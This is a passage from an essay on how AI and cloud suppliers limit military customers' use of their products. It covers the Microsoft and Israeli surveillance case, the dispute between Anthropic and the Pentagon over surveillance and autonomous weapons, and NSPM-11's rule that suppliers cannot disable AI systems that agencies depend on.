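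After an attack, analysts can use such an archive to return to a call that had seemed harmless, which may help them find the attacker's contacts. But millions of people under no suspicion lose their privacy, and a stored remark can later be used to justify an arrest or a strike. Microsoft examined its own business records and not its customer's files, so it could see how much storage the unit used and where, but not what was in the calls. A supplier whose software runs on a military's own disconnected computers would see even less.

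The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law has not caught up with what AI can do with data about citizens. The government held that elected leaders and the courts should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a contractor should not be able to veto lawful missions. The government's argument is strongest for systems already in combat, since an aircrew cannot renegotiate a contract while a missile is approaching, while Anthropic's is strongest before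 a sale, when the customer can still choose another supplier.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which their personnel depend, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. A US supplier could therefore probably not disable services to an American unit in the way Microsoft did to the Israeli one.

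A contract could still prohibit certain uses without giving the supplier a remote switch, but someone with access to secret work would have to enforce it. Company policies are also easy to reverse. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Such limits matter less for radio classifiers than for cloud storage and language models, because an army with good recordings can train a network as small as CNN2 by itself.
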